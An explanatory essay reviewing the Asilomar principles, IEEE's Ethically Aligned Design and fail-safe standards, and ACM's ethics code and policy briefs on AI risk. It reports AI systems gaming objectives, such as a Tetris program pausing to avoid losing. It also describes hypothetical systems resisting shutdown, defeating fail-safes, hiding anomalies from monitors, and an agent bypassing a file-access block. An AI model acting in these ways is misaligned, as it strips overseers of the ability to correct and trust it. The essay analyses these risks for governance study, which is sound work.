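Bill Hibbard, who had written on AI safety and ethics, refused to sign because the principles did not call on developers to tell everyone what their advanced AI systems are for and how they work. The two principles on transparency covered only the causes of harm and decisions in court. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) expected advanced AI to influence people in ways too subtle for them to notice. For example, talking machines kept as constant companions could nudge people towards political opinions. Without disclosure, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret vague principles in good faith.

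Critics could object that publishing methods would help people who want to build dangerous AI. Hibbard answered that respectable companies also hide things in secret software, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on emissions tests. He thought governments could detect secret AI projects by their heavy use of processors, electricity and data. He also cited Ng's view that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so, because data is the real barrier.

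This part of the answer is weak because a year could matter a great deal if AI were improving itself quickly. A better solution would be for developers to tell the public what a system is for, which carries little risk, and show inspectors in confidence how it works. That would meet much of Hibbard's concern, though people would still have to trust the inspectors.

FLI invited Hibbard to its 2015 conference but not to Asilomar. He believed that he or either of two like-minded colleagues could have argued for a strong transparency principle there. The principle might still not have won 90% of a vote that included executives from Google, IBM and Apple.

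### The charge of self-regulation

Blue and Hogan object to the whole method, arguing that FLI borrowed the biologists' 1975 model along with its main fault, which was to let the developers of a technology decide which risks deserved attention. They think the outcome was worse in 2017 because the biologists had worked mostly with public money and discussed laboratory hazards they understood, whereas many people at the 2017 meeting had a financial stake in AI and spent their time on speculative dangers. Berg had warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominated a field, it would be too late for scientists to agree rules with the public.

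Blue and Hogan also see the principles as a way to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. They think longtermism draws attention away from racism, surveillance and other harms that researchers have already documented, and from the companies responsible.

Some of the evidence for this is wrong. Besides overstating the attendance, the two authors list Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics, but her name is in the caption to FLI's photograph. Kate Crawford, who studied discrimination in data, spoke on a panel about AI and law. The panel on policy and governance included Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Only one of the conference's five half-day sessions was about superintelligence, and another was about human-level AI.

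The main criticism of FLI still holds after these corrections. A meeting of 160 invited guests is even less open to the public than a meeting of 1,000, and the omission of discrimination from the principles is harder to excuse if people who studied it were there. Blue and Hogan also make good points about the wording. Principle 12, for instance, gives people control over data they generate but not over data that others collect about them.

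FLI's best defence against the charge that it wants companies to govern themselves is that it now campaigns for government intervention, which self-regulation is a way to avoid. In February 2026 its president, Max Tegmark, said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to act. Principle 18 merely advised avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, but in September 2026 FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York at which ministers and UN officials called for talks on a binding treaty. These actions answer the charge, but they don't show that the public had any say in 2017, and experts can dominate the drafting of a law as easily as that of a list of principles.

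### California's resolutions

California's legislature gave the principles their best-known official endorsement. Assemblyman Kevin Kiley led the effort to pass *ACR 215* (2018), which the state Senate approved by 39 votes to none on 30 August 2018. It expressed support for the 23 principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for public policy on it. As a resolution, it stated an opinion but created no duties for companies and no agency to supervise them.

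Five years later, Assemblyman Josh Hoover tried to repeat the endorsement in almost identical words. The California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) passed the Assembly by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023, but failed after getting no further than the Senate's judiciary committee. No organisation had registered support or opposition. On 23 August, the day ACR 96 reached that committee, the state filed the California Legislature's *SCR 17* (2023), which backed the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a document about near-term ethics concerns. The timing alone doesn't show that senators preferred the Blueprint, since nobody voted against the Asilomar principles.

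*23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests how legislators could support the principles so easily. Staff praised the principles for putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, though none of the 23 mentions profits. They also wrote that the resolution did "not speak specifically to the existential threat" that AI company leaders had warned about that May, even though the analysis reprinted in full principle 21, on "catastrophic or existential risks".

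## What did IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design say about superintelligence, and what became of it?

A month before the Asilomar conference, IEEE circulated a draft of Ethically Aligned Design, its guide to the ethics of AI. The draft included a seven-page chapter on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. The chapter treated loss of control as an engineering problem and gave developers more specific advice than the Asilomar principles did. But IEEE left it out of the finished guide in 2019. The project also led to a series of voluntary technical standards, and the one closest to the chapter's subject is about designing machines to fail safely.

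### How volunteers drafted the guide

Havens (2017), who directed the IEEE Global Initiative, wrote in *Ethically Aligned Standards* that the initiative launched in April 2016. Its task was to write a practical guide for technologists, and he noted that the result was not a professional code of ethics. Volunteers did the work in committees, mostly by phone. Winfield (2016), a roboticist who co-chaired the committee on general principles, recalled "a very demanding timetable" and a face-to-face meeting in The Hague at the end of August.

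IEEE released the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016. More than a hundred people had contributed to its eight sections, which covered subjects such as personal data, autonomous weapons and law. Each section listed "issues" with "candidate recommendations", and IEEE counted over eighty issues in total. Anyone could email comments until March 2017, and IEEE received over 200 pages of them. A second draft, with five new sections, followed in December 2017, and the first edition came out in 2019.

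A disclaimer in IEEE's summary of the second draft of Ethically Aligned Design described the recommendations as the "informed opinions of Committee members" and not the views of IEEE, and the 2019 edition carried a similar one. So although IEEE was willing to circulate the AGI chapter, its publication is not evidence of what the organization's more than 400,000 members believed.

### Who wrote the AGI chapter

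The chapter's committee had six members and was the smallest of the eight. One co-chair, Malo Bourgon, was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI safe. The other, Richard Mallah, directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, worked on AI safety, and Carrick Flynn was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Yampolskiy, who later defended Asilomar's principle 19, was also a member. None of the six appears to have been a sceptic, with the possible exception of Selman, who had reported the doubts of AAAI's panel in 2009.

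AAAI's panel may have had an interest in a reassuring answer, but most of IEEE's committee had built their careers on concern about the risks of advanced AI. They relied heavily on their own circle for evidence, citing papers by Christiano, Yampolskiy and MIRI's researchers, and books and articles by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran Flynn's institute. Unlike AAAI's panel, they cited their sources, so readers could look up the arguments.

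Safety researchers had joined other committees too. Tallinn helped write about building values into machines, and two members of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk worked on the general principles. Mallah also chaired the autonomous weapons committee, which included Russell and Horvitz. One researcher who had worked on the AGI chapter in The Hague was pleased that a major IEEE document had a good section on long-term safety.

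Volunteers who already cared about superintelligence brought the subject into IEEE. Open committees normally work this way, and lawyers likewise wrote much of the section on law. But the chapter is therefore weak evidence that worry about superintelligence had spread among engineers.

### More capable systems and unintended behaviour

The first issue the committee raised was that as AI systems become more capable, "unanticipated or unintended behavior becomes increasingly dangerous". Designers often give a system an objective function, a score to maximise. If the score only roughly matches what they want, a weak system may do little harm, but a stronger one raises the score in ways nobody intended.

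In IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, commenter Nathan Obrien described a real program that played Tetris. The program earned points for placing pieces quickly, so it dropped them carelessly, and when it was about to lose, it paused the game indefinitely. This is harmless in Tetris, but a program that controlled machinery could do serious damage by pursuing its score in the same way.

The committee listed other failures from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. A system might seize control of the signal that measures its performance, behave badly in conditions unlike those in its training, or try something dangerous while learning by trial and error. The committee also repeated Omohundro's argument that capable systems will tend to gather resources and protect themselves.

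Its advice was that research teams should put "significantly more effort" into safety as capabilities grow, and should adopt the habit of computer security experts, who look for the ways a system could fail. It also set five goals for every AI research team:

- contribute to research on known safety problems;
- make systems' reasoning understandable to the people operating them;
- build secure environments for testing systems that may be unsafe;
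- make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar conditions or a sudden gain in their own abilities;
- make systems corrigible, so that they help their operators to shut them down or modify them, "or at least do not resist".

The last of these is close to a specification, because a developer can test it by trying to switch the system off. An Asilomar principle that calls for "commensurate" efforts can't be tested in this way. But a system that accepts shutdown in the laboratory might not do so after it becomes more capable, and the committee offered no method for ruling that out.

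In his comments on the second draft, the engineer Emil Vlad raised a difficulty with making AI reasoning understandable. He wrote that people use AI on some problems because they cannot solve them, so they may not be able to follow the solutions either. He saw this as a trade-off between risks and benefits, to be settled with the people affected. That seems reasonable for a medical diagnosis, but it works less well for the committee's main worry, because people who cannot tell why a system acts as it does may not know what risk they are accepting.

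### Why safety is hard to add later

The committee also warned that retrofitting safety into a highly capable system might be difficult. It compared AI with the brain, which natural selection produced by keeping whatever worked. Nobody could easily rebuild a brain to make its owner trustworthy with unchecked power, and AI produced by brute force might be just as hard to correct. The committee imagined perfectly rational and understandable AI as the opposite extreme. It expected real systems to fall in between, combining human design with "hill climbing", in which a computer makes many small changes and keeps those that improve the result.

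The chapter's best illustration is the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording the text's length at the start. This saved memory but made it easy for a program to copy more text than it had room for. Decades later, attackers still exploit the resulting errors. The committee thought C's designers might have avoided the problem if they had considered security from the beginning.

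C's designers could have chosen a safer option, but in 2016 the committee could not name a way of building AI that was as powerful as the usual methods and easier to align with people's interests. It could only advise teams to "take great care" in choosing a method. Developers have since built the most capable models mainly by gradient descent, one of the committee's examples of hill climbing, so they are nearer the end of the range that the committee considered harder to correct.

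The same part of the chapter called a system "safe by design" if it would not need outside restraints, provided everything goes to plan. A system fails this test if it has strong reasons to manipulate its operators and cannot do so only because they have limited its actions. The committee still wanted developers to use restraints as a backup, in case the design turned out to be wrong. These included sealed test environments, monitors and tripwires, which trigger an alarm or a shutdown when a system crosses a set line.

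### Review boards for AI projects

Under its third issue, the committee noted that researchers would face increasingly complicated ethical questions, including whether some AI systems might matter morally. It added that people tend to judge their own projects too favourably, and proposed a review board at any organisation trying to build very capable and autonomous AI.

These boards would differ from ethics review at a conference in one important way. Conference reviewers read about experiments that are already finished, whereas the committee wanted boards to follow a project from its start. It also wanted them to agree in advance which events would trigger a special review, and suggested three:

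- a system performs dramatically better than expected;
- a system rapidly improves itself;
- a system resists correction.

This is more practical than Asilomar's principle 22 on self-improving AI, which named no such triggers. But the committee gave the boards too little authority. It asked for impartial experts, but let each organisation set up its own board and did not give the boards power to stop a project. It presented them partly as a way to protect companies from legal liability and damage to their reputations. A board that a company appoints for those reasons may find it awkward to recommend abandoning the company's main product.

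The committee worried about operators' motives as well as their mistakes. It urged researchers to look for designs that would turn out well "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". This goal is hard to combine with corrigibility, because operators who can modify a system for any purpose can modify it for a bad one, and a system that resists bad modifications is no longer fully corrigible. The committee recommended both properties without explaining how developers should trade one off against the other.

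### A change on the scale of the industrial revolution

The last issue was that future AI might affect the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The committee began with the benefits, "unprecedented levels of global prosperity", and then said that a good outcome was "by no means guaranteed" without a concerted effort. It did not mention human extinction in the chapter. An engineer who agreed that powerful machines with badly specified goals are dangerous could accept most of the chapter.

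Its recommendations were about how researchers share what they know. The committee wanted them to discuss safety problems freely across companies and countries, and institutions to let staff raise concerns about their own laboratory in public "without fear of retribution". It thought the case for openness was "not quite so clear-cut" for research that makes AI more capable, and advised weighing the risks of publishing such work. This advice was unusual in a document from a society that publishes a large share of the world's engineering research, though the committee did not suggest that IEEE change what it published.

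Finally, *Ethically Aligned Design* encouraged developers to adopt a norm from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that superintelligence should serve all humanity. Asilomar's principle 23 repeats this norm almost word for word. The two documents are not independent evidence of agreement, because Mallah worked for the institute that organised Asilomar, and Selman and Yampolskiy were also involved in Asilomar.

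### A more guarded second draft

IEEE's 2017 summary renamed the subject "Alleged Artificial General Intelligence". The first draft had stated as fact that unintended behaviour grows more dangerous with capability, but the summary attributed this claim to "some theories". Whoever edited it seems to have been wary of large claims about machines in general, because the summary also refers to the "alleged potential for autonomous capacity of intelligent technical systems".

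Some changes softened the text, but others strengthened or broadened its warnings. In 2016, the committee wrote that some kinds of AI would be much harder to align than others. A year later, the summary called it "likely that not all AGI-level architectures can be aligned with human interests", which implies that developers should not build some of them. The summary also gave misuse and poor design equal prominence as sources of risk, whereas the 2016 chapter had mostly covered machines causing harm that nobody intended.

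About 70 individuals and groups commented on the second draft. Sixteen submissions came from groups at the University of Virginia, mostly its engineering school, and others came from Intel, civil liberties organisations and a retired head of nuclear reactor safety research. Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, wrote that fear-mongering does not work and that "we have to stop the imagery of men and robots taking over!" She objected to the pictures but did not dispute the chapter's argument.

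Obrien wanted more attention to the danger. He retold Bostrom's story of a machine that fills the Earth with paperclip factories, and another in which a machine told to make people smile fixes their faces in permanent grins. He then objected to the guide's subtitle, which gave the aim as prioritising human well-being. A machine meant to make people happy might put electrodes in their brains, he argued, so he preferred the words "good and aligned".

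This was a shrewd objection, since the AGI committee had warned about this kind of loosely specified goal. The guide's editors could reply that well-being was a standard by which people would judge AI, not a score for AI to maximise. That reply holds only if developers keep the standard separate from the score, and they may be tempted to build any measure of success into their systems.

Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan objected that the section on accountability assigned work to courts and legislatures but none to universities or professional societies such as IEEE. "We seem to be pushing issues of accountability off to someone other than us", he wrote. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester, also welcomed the draft but did not trust industries to police themselves, and asked IEEE to recommend independent checks.

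### Missing from the 2019 edition

None of the eleven chapters in the 2019 edition is about AGI. In the acknowledgements, IEEE thanked Bourgon and Mallah for their committee's "ongoing work" and said it had been unable to include their chapter "for timing reasons". It also left out the chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality (technologies such as virtual reality headsets). The three chapters could appear in the guide or in other IEEE publications once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them.

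The explanation is plausible. IEEE had planned for committees to vote on every recommendation before the final version, and a committee of a few volunteers could easily miss a deadline. Still, these three were among four subjects that the 2017 summary had grouped under "Future Technology Concerns", and only the fourth, on machines that detect or display emotion, made it into the book. Autonomous weapons were contentious politically and AGI scientifically, so their chapters may have had a harder time in review. That would not explain the loss of extended reality, which was much less divisive, and IEEE gave no sign that anyone had rejected the AGI chapter's arguments.

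The finished guide gave readers a different picture of the risks. Its opening pages mention privacy, discrimination, lost skills, economic harm, the security of critical infrastructure and "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being". Under one of its eight general principles, developers should guard against "all potential misuses and risks" of systems in operation, which could include catastrophe but doesn't single it out. The guide does call for rules to ensure "effective human control" over decisions that people should never delegate to machines. The missing chapter was about what happens if people can't keep control, but the guide's call for rules assumes that they can if they choose to.

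### From the guide to the 7000 standards

From the start, the initiative also aimed to supply ideas for IEEE's technical standards. By the second draft, it had inspired eleven projects, numbered P7000 to P7010 (the P marks a standard still in development). P7000 was a general process for dealing with ethical concerns when designing a system. Four others covered personal data, including that of schoolchildren and employees, and the remaining projects covered topics including transparency, bias, well-being and software that nudges people's behaviour. Most addressed near-term ethics concerns, and none had AGI or superintelligence in its title.

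Standards suited IEEE because engineers can test a product against a procedure more easily than against a norm about all humanity. The initiative also led to a certification programme for the ethics of autonomous systems, which partly answered people like Nippoldt who wanted outside checks. IEEE cited the 2019 guide and the 7000 series in its comments on the first draft of the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The series is voluntary, though, like IEEE's other standards.

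### Fail-safe design

P7009 was the project closest in subject to the missing chapter. It concerned fail-safe mechanisms for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, meaning features that limit the harm when something goes wrong. IEEE approved the project in June 2017 and published the finished standard, IEEE 7009, on 5 July 2024 (IEEE, 2024). The standard was still active in 2026, and IEEE offers it free of charge through its GET Program.

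The standard is meant for developers, users and regulators. *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an entry in StandICT.eu's European catalogue, describes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails. The procedures grade this from weak to strong and include instructions for improving a poor result. A buyer could write such a grade into a contract. The working group drew partly on published research. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, its chair, Wallace, introduced a public release of the evidence the group had used.

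This needs more than an off switch because, as Vlad pointed out in his comments on the 2017 draft, some systems cause accidents by stopping. An aircraft's flight management system, for example, has to keep working in some reduced form until the plane is on the ground. The same problem would arise with an AI system that ran a hospital or a power grid. Even if the system did nothing to resist, people could depend on it so much that they couldn't switch it off in practice.

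A fail-safe may not work on a system that resists it. A brake that stops a train when the driver lets go of the handle works because nothing in the train tries to disable it. The AGI committee was concerned about systems that would have a reason to keep their fail-safes from working, and it regarded fail-safes as a backup for a sound design. IEEE's summary of 7009 mentions neither superintelligence nor resistance to shutdown. The standard may well make ordinary robots and vehicles safer, and its methods could be useful for more capable AI, but a good grade would not establish that a system was "safe by design" in the committee's sense.

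IEEE was also slow. It took seven years to go from approving a project to publishing a standard, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the sixth. If safety is as hard to retrofit as the AGI committee believed, a standard published after developers have chosen their methods can do little to influence that choice, which is the most important one.

In November 2024, IEEE approved a companion project, P7009.1, which was still in development in 2026. The planned *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* will define capabilities that help people intervene when a system already in use behaves anomalously, which brings it closer to the loss-of-control problem. Intervention will depend on operators or monitoring software recognising the anomaly, which is easy when a delivery robot drives in circles but much harder when a system has learned to look normal while someone is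 checking.

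## What do the ACM's ethics code and policy statements ask of people who build AI?

In its 2018 code of ethics, ACM gave everyone in computing the same general duties and left people who build AI to work out how to apply them, whereas IEEE's volunteers wrote separate advice for particular kinds of technology. The ACM code has a fairly plain rule about releasing systems whose risks nobody can predict, though it does not mention loss of control. In October 2025, one of the ACM committees that advise governments published a brief on AI systems that could escape human control.

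### How the 2018 code replaced the 1992 one

The previous code dated from October 1992, when the World Wide Web was new. ACM (1992) set out 24 "imperatives", each completing a promise that began "As an ACM member I will". A task force led by Don Gotterbarn, who had also worked on the 1992 code, published the first of three drafts of a replacement in December 2016. Members and others commented online, by email and at workshops, and members could also fill in a survey on the third draft until 10 February 2018. ACM's Council adopted the new code on 22 June 2018, and ACM (2018) announced it on 17 July after what it called a "transparent, two-year process".

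The new code applies to all "computing professionals", including students and people who don't belong to ACM, although ACM can enforce it only against members. Its principles begin with "should" instead of the old code's "I will". *ACM Code of Ethics*, the task force's explanation of the third draft in Communications of the ACM, counted 76 uses of "should" and three of "must". The task force reasoned that principles sometimes conflict, and a person who "must" follow two conflicting principles will break the code whatever they do. That is a fair point, but softer wording also makes it harder to show that anyone has broken the code.

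Some commenters wanted explicit principles on AI. The task force declined, explaining in Communications of the ACM that such principles were too specific for a code covering all of computing, and that people could derive their duties from the general ones. For example, it said that under principle 2.5, on evaluating systems, people working in AI should analyse in advance "the potential future impacts of self-mutating code". This resembles the concern behind Asilomar's principle 22, on self-improving AI, but the example appeared in the magazine article, not in the code. The task force did not strictly follow its own policy, because the final text of 2.5 singles out machine learning for special care.

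AAAI adapted its code of professional ethics from ACM's, and the International Federation for Information Processing adopted the ACM code as its own.

### Avoiding harm and reporting danger

Principle 1.2 of the ACM's code is "Avoid harm". ACM (2018) defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". Its examples are injury, the destruction or disclosure of information, and damage to property, reputation or the environment. The second draft listed "unjustified death" first. The final version leaves death out, but this makes little practical difference because the list is not exhaustive and death is obviously a harm. The code has no separate category for harm on a very large scale, and no guidance on how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a probable benefit.

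In 1992 ACM prohibited any use of computing that resulted in harm to users, employees, employers or the public. The 2018 code lets professionals intentionally build harm into a system if they ensure that it is "ethically justified". The task force made this change after people pointed out that military and police systems sometimes have to cause harm. But builders judge whether their own system is justified, and the code does not require them to ask anyone else. ACM warns against reading the exception too broadly. In a classroom exercise printed with the code, a programmer called Pat writes careless guidance software for a bomb meant to destroy missile sites, and thinks this is acceptable because principle 1.2 allows intentional harm. Students have to identify the principles Pat has overlooked.

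The most useful part of Principle 1.2 for AI safety is a duty to report danger. The 1992 version covered signs of danger that might cause "serious personal or social damage". The 2018 version sets a much lower threshold, covering any sign of a risk that "might result in harm". A professional whose leaders fail to deal with the risk may have to blow the whistle. Professionals should assess the situation carefully before reporting, because careless reports can also do harm.

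### Unpredictable systems and infrastructure

Under Principle 2.5, professionals should give "comprehensive and thorough evaluations" of systems and their risks, and take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, people must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Professionals must also tell the "appropriate parties" about anything that might lead to major risk. The 1992 version already covered thorough evaluations and reports of danger, but not the special care with machine learning or the rule on deployment.

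The rule on deployment is firmer than most of the code, and it applies to almost any advanced AI model, since developers regularly discover abilities and faults in their models after release. But reassessing a system in use works best when harm appears gradually and people can repair it. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice will draw complaints, and its developer can correct it. If a system might help someone make a biological weapon, or might copy itself out of its developer's reach, the first clear sign of trouble could come too late. A careful reader might conclude that such a system should not be deployed at all, but the rule also permits a developer to release it and keep checking.

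Under principle 3.7, leaders have an added responsibility for systems that become part of "the infrastructure of society". Leaders include anyone with influence, teaching duties or managerial duties. They should monitor how much society relies on a system, and where no suitable standards of care exist, professionals have a duty to ensure that someone develops them. A developer who followed 3.7 would at least notice if people were coming to depend on an AI system too heavily to switch it off. But the code doesn't limit how dependent people may become, and a company that profits from their dependence has little reason to limit it.

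ACM illustrates both principles with an invented product, Blocker Plus, which filters web pages for schools and libraries. Its makers let it learn from users' feedback, and activists exploited this to make it block pages on vaccination, climate change and gay and lesbian marriage. ACM concluded that the makers needed to take extraordinary care under Principle 2.5 and had to correct the fault under Principle 3.7. The case is a sensible example of near-term ethics concerns, but none of ACM's five case studies involves a system that resists correction.

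### Releasing a half-tested agent

Suppose a company has built an AI agent to run commands on its customers' computers. The company's lead test engineer planned eight weeks of tests. After three weeks, her manager hears that a rival is about to launch a similar product and tells her to release the agent on Friday. In one test, the agent bypassed a block on its access to some files, and she does not yet know why.

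Principle 2.5 requires her to tell the appropriate parties about the incident with the files, because it might lead to major risk. Three weeks of an eight-week plan is hardly a thorough evaluation. But the manager can reply that the company will watch the agent closely after release, and 2.5 seems to allow that. The code does not specify how many tests are enough or how often "frequent" is.

Principle 1.3, on honesty, is clearer. She should disclose the agent's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties, and neither she nor her manager may tell customers that testing is complete. Under Principle 2.9, on security, the company should also guard against misuse, and where harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". She can't yet say whether harm is predictable, because the remaining five weeks of tests were meant to show that.

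Her position under 1.2 is awkward for the same reason. She must report the risk to her manager. If he ignores her, she may need to take it further, but only after a careful assessment, which he has stopped her from making. If she waits until she is sure, the agent will already be on customers' machines. The 1992 code suggested that she seek advice from other computing professionals. The 2018 code dropped that suggestion but doesn't prevent her from seeking advice.

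The code also doesn't make clear whom she should tell outside the company. Principle 1.7 protects confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, and even then she should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". A regulator would presumably qualify if one were responsible for AI agents, but a journalist probably would not. Customers are a hard case because they are the people at risk.

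The code does support refusing to take part. Under 2.6, a professional's "ethical judgment should be the final guide" in deciding whether to work on an assignment. The 1992 version gave the same advice but added that a contract or the law might still oblige someone to proceed, a caveat the new code omits. If the company has a rule that only managers decide release dates, she should consider challenging it through normal channels before breaking it, and accept the consequences if she breaks it. Her manager also has duties under 3.4, which says it is unacceptable for leaders to set up processes that negligently allow violations of the code.

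Even so, the company can dismiss her and release the agent without her. ACM cannot discipline the company because it is not a member. She may also believe that the rival will release something worse unless her company moves first, but the code doesn't address whether that is a good reason to hurry.

### Complaints and penalties

Expulsion was the only penalty in the 1992 code. The task force wanted lighter penalties as well, so that ACM could distinguish between minor and serious violations. In 2022, ACM's enforcement procedure allowed a letter of admonishment, counselling, community service, a ban on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals, suspension, or expulsion.

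A complaint goes first to the chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics. Under the 2022 procedure, the complainant normally had to file it within 180 days of the violation. The chair could drop the case, offer the member a settlement or go ahead with an inquiry. A member who disputed the chair's recommendation could have a hearing before the Council or accept one before three Council members. If the Council heard the case, a penalty needed the votes of three-quarters of all its members. The committee finished revising the policy in March 2024. ACM now sends appeals to a separate committee, which expects new material rather than a request to reconsider the old evidence.

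This procedure suits a dispute about harassment better than one about a dangerous product. A fault in an AI system may take more than 180 days to discover, although the chair could accept a late complaint. The chair and ACM's chief executive could also decline a case if another organisation had a more substantial interest in it, or if it was already before a court or government investigators. The engineer's complaint about her manager could easily fail on either ground.

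People have made few complaints under the code. Between 2018 and early 2023, according to *Communications of the ACM*, ACM received five to ten code complaints a year, and only two to five fell within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. It also received 10 to 15 harassment complaints a year, and about 100 about plagiarism and other publication misconduct. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* gives lower figures for publication complaints, with 66 in the 2024 financial year and 82 in 2025. ACM has not published how many code complaints concerned AI, but there can't have been many, given that it received so few across all of computing.

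ACM sometimes imposes serious penalties. Communications of the ACM mentions a case in which repeated ethical violations led to a ban and the loss of membership. According to SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on how people use computers, violators may lose the right to organise or attend conferences, and ACM keeps a database of violations so that penalties apply across its activities. Such a ban would seriously affect a professor, but it might make no difference to an engineer who works on unpublished models at a company.

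The ethics committee knows that the code has limited reach. In *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, Wolf listed two projects with budgets of $5,000 each for 2023–24, one on applying the code to non-members and one on its role in AI ethics. The committee had also begun working with UNESCO on using the code in a framework for AI accountability. Only four of the committee's 21 members worked in industry, as far as Wolf knew. A few months before the code was adopted, ACM's Future of Computing Academy had proposed changing peer review instead, to require researchers to discuss the harmful effects of their work.

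### Does reading the code change what developers decide?

ACM rarely enforces its code, but the code might still work by persuasion. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States who had at least five years' experience. They asked each person to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the others that it rested on the ACM code. The second group also saw a short version of the code and got a link to the full text. The students saw a draft of the 2018 code because the final version was not ready.

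Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios on matters such as collecting users' data, taking code home, and honesty with customers. The researchers had drawn most of the scenarios from questions that programmers had posted online. For each one, people chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, among either students or professionals. Excluding students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page did not change this result.

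One scenario resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat a pollution test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the ACM's ethics code, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes developers will consult the code before releasing a dangerous AI system.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the code has no effect at all. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 27 percentage points or more on a question that divided people evenly. The researchers' correction for testing 11 scenarios made differences even harder to detect. On the scenario about a responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 59% of the rest. The study was too small to tell whether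 that 12-point gap was chance or a useful effect. The control group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general appeal to ethics.

McNamara and colleagues acknowledged that more participants might have produced significant results, and that they had measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that having an up-to-date code was still "an admirable thing for ACM to do", but that the profession needed to find out what else would promote ethical behaviour. In other fields, several earlier studies had found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, but two had found no significant effect.

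Scandals are one possible alternative, since engineers may recall them more easily than principle 2.5. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to write the cheating software, a statistically significant difference from the other students. This doesn't prove that the story influenced them, because students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

A code can also help someone who has already made up their mind. The engineer who wants to delay the agent could use it to show her manager that her profession supports her, which is easier than raising a personal objection. McNamara and colleagues had people answer a questionnaire privately, so they could not observe this use.

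### Policy statements from 2017 to 2023

ACM's policy committees write for governments and institutions as well as developers. Their statements reflect the committees' expertise, and ACM members do not vote on them.

In January 2017, the same month as the Asilomar conference, ACM's US committee issued seven principles on algorithmic transparency and accountability. They covered awareness of bias, ways for people to challenge decisions, responsibility for outcomes, explanation, the origin of data, records that allow audits, and testing. An institution would remain responsible for an algorithm's decisions even if it could not explain how the algorithm reached them. The committee was concerned with decisions about things like jobs and credit, and wanted routine tests for discrimination, a subject the Asilomar principles did not cover. It did not mention loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

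The US and European committees replaced these with nine principles for responsible algorithmic systems in October 2022. They added requirements on security, maintenance and environmental impact, and a "legitimacy and competency" principle that requires designers to have both the expertise and the authorisation to build a system. They also called for assessments to confirm that a system's risks are in proportion to the problem it addresses. That test could stop a reckless project if the assessor took catastrophic risk seriously. But the committees again did not mention loss of control or catastrophic misuse, and they emphasised discrimination as the main harm.

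ChatGPT appeared a month later. In June 2023 the US committee published principles for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and warned in the introduction that such systems could cause "catastrophic harm". The warning was about the scale of harm and did not specify a cause, such as loss of control or a particular misuse. The committee nevertheless set a strong first principle, that no high-risk system should operate without adequate safeguards, including human oversight, and a consensus among those affected that the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. The other principles covered more familiar problems such as ownership, personal data, errors and energy use. In calling for human oversight, the committee assumed that people would be able to stop a system, as IEEE did in calling for human control.

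### The 2025 brief on agentic AI

ACM's European policy committee questioned that assumption in October 2025. Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) warned in the brief *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* that AI agents can "evolve unpredictably", interact with one another and "operate beyond meaningful human control". They defined agentic AI as systems that can set or refine plans and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight, which would include the half-tested agent. Part of the brief explains how self-optimising technologies could escape human control, according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025).

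This brief names loss of control and treats it as a present concern for regulators. Gerhard Schimpf, one of its seven authors, said that anyone who had predicted such systems 15 years earlier would have seemed to be "dreaming up a science fiction novel". AAAI's panel had discussed the possibility in 2009 but thought it unlikely.

The brief was less specific about what might follow. In its announcement, ACM highlighted economic displacement, misinformation and environmental damage, and did not mention weapons or mass death. A reader could therefore take "beyond human control" to mean a trading program that nobody supervises properly, or a system that prevents people from stopping it. Both would need better oversight, but only the second would need safeguards that work even when the system tries to defeat them.

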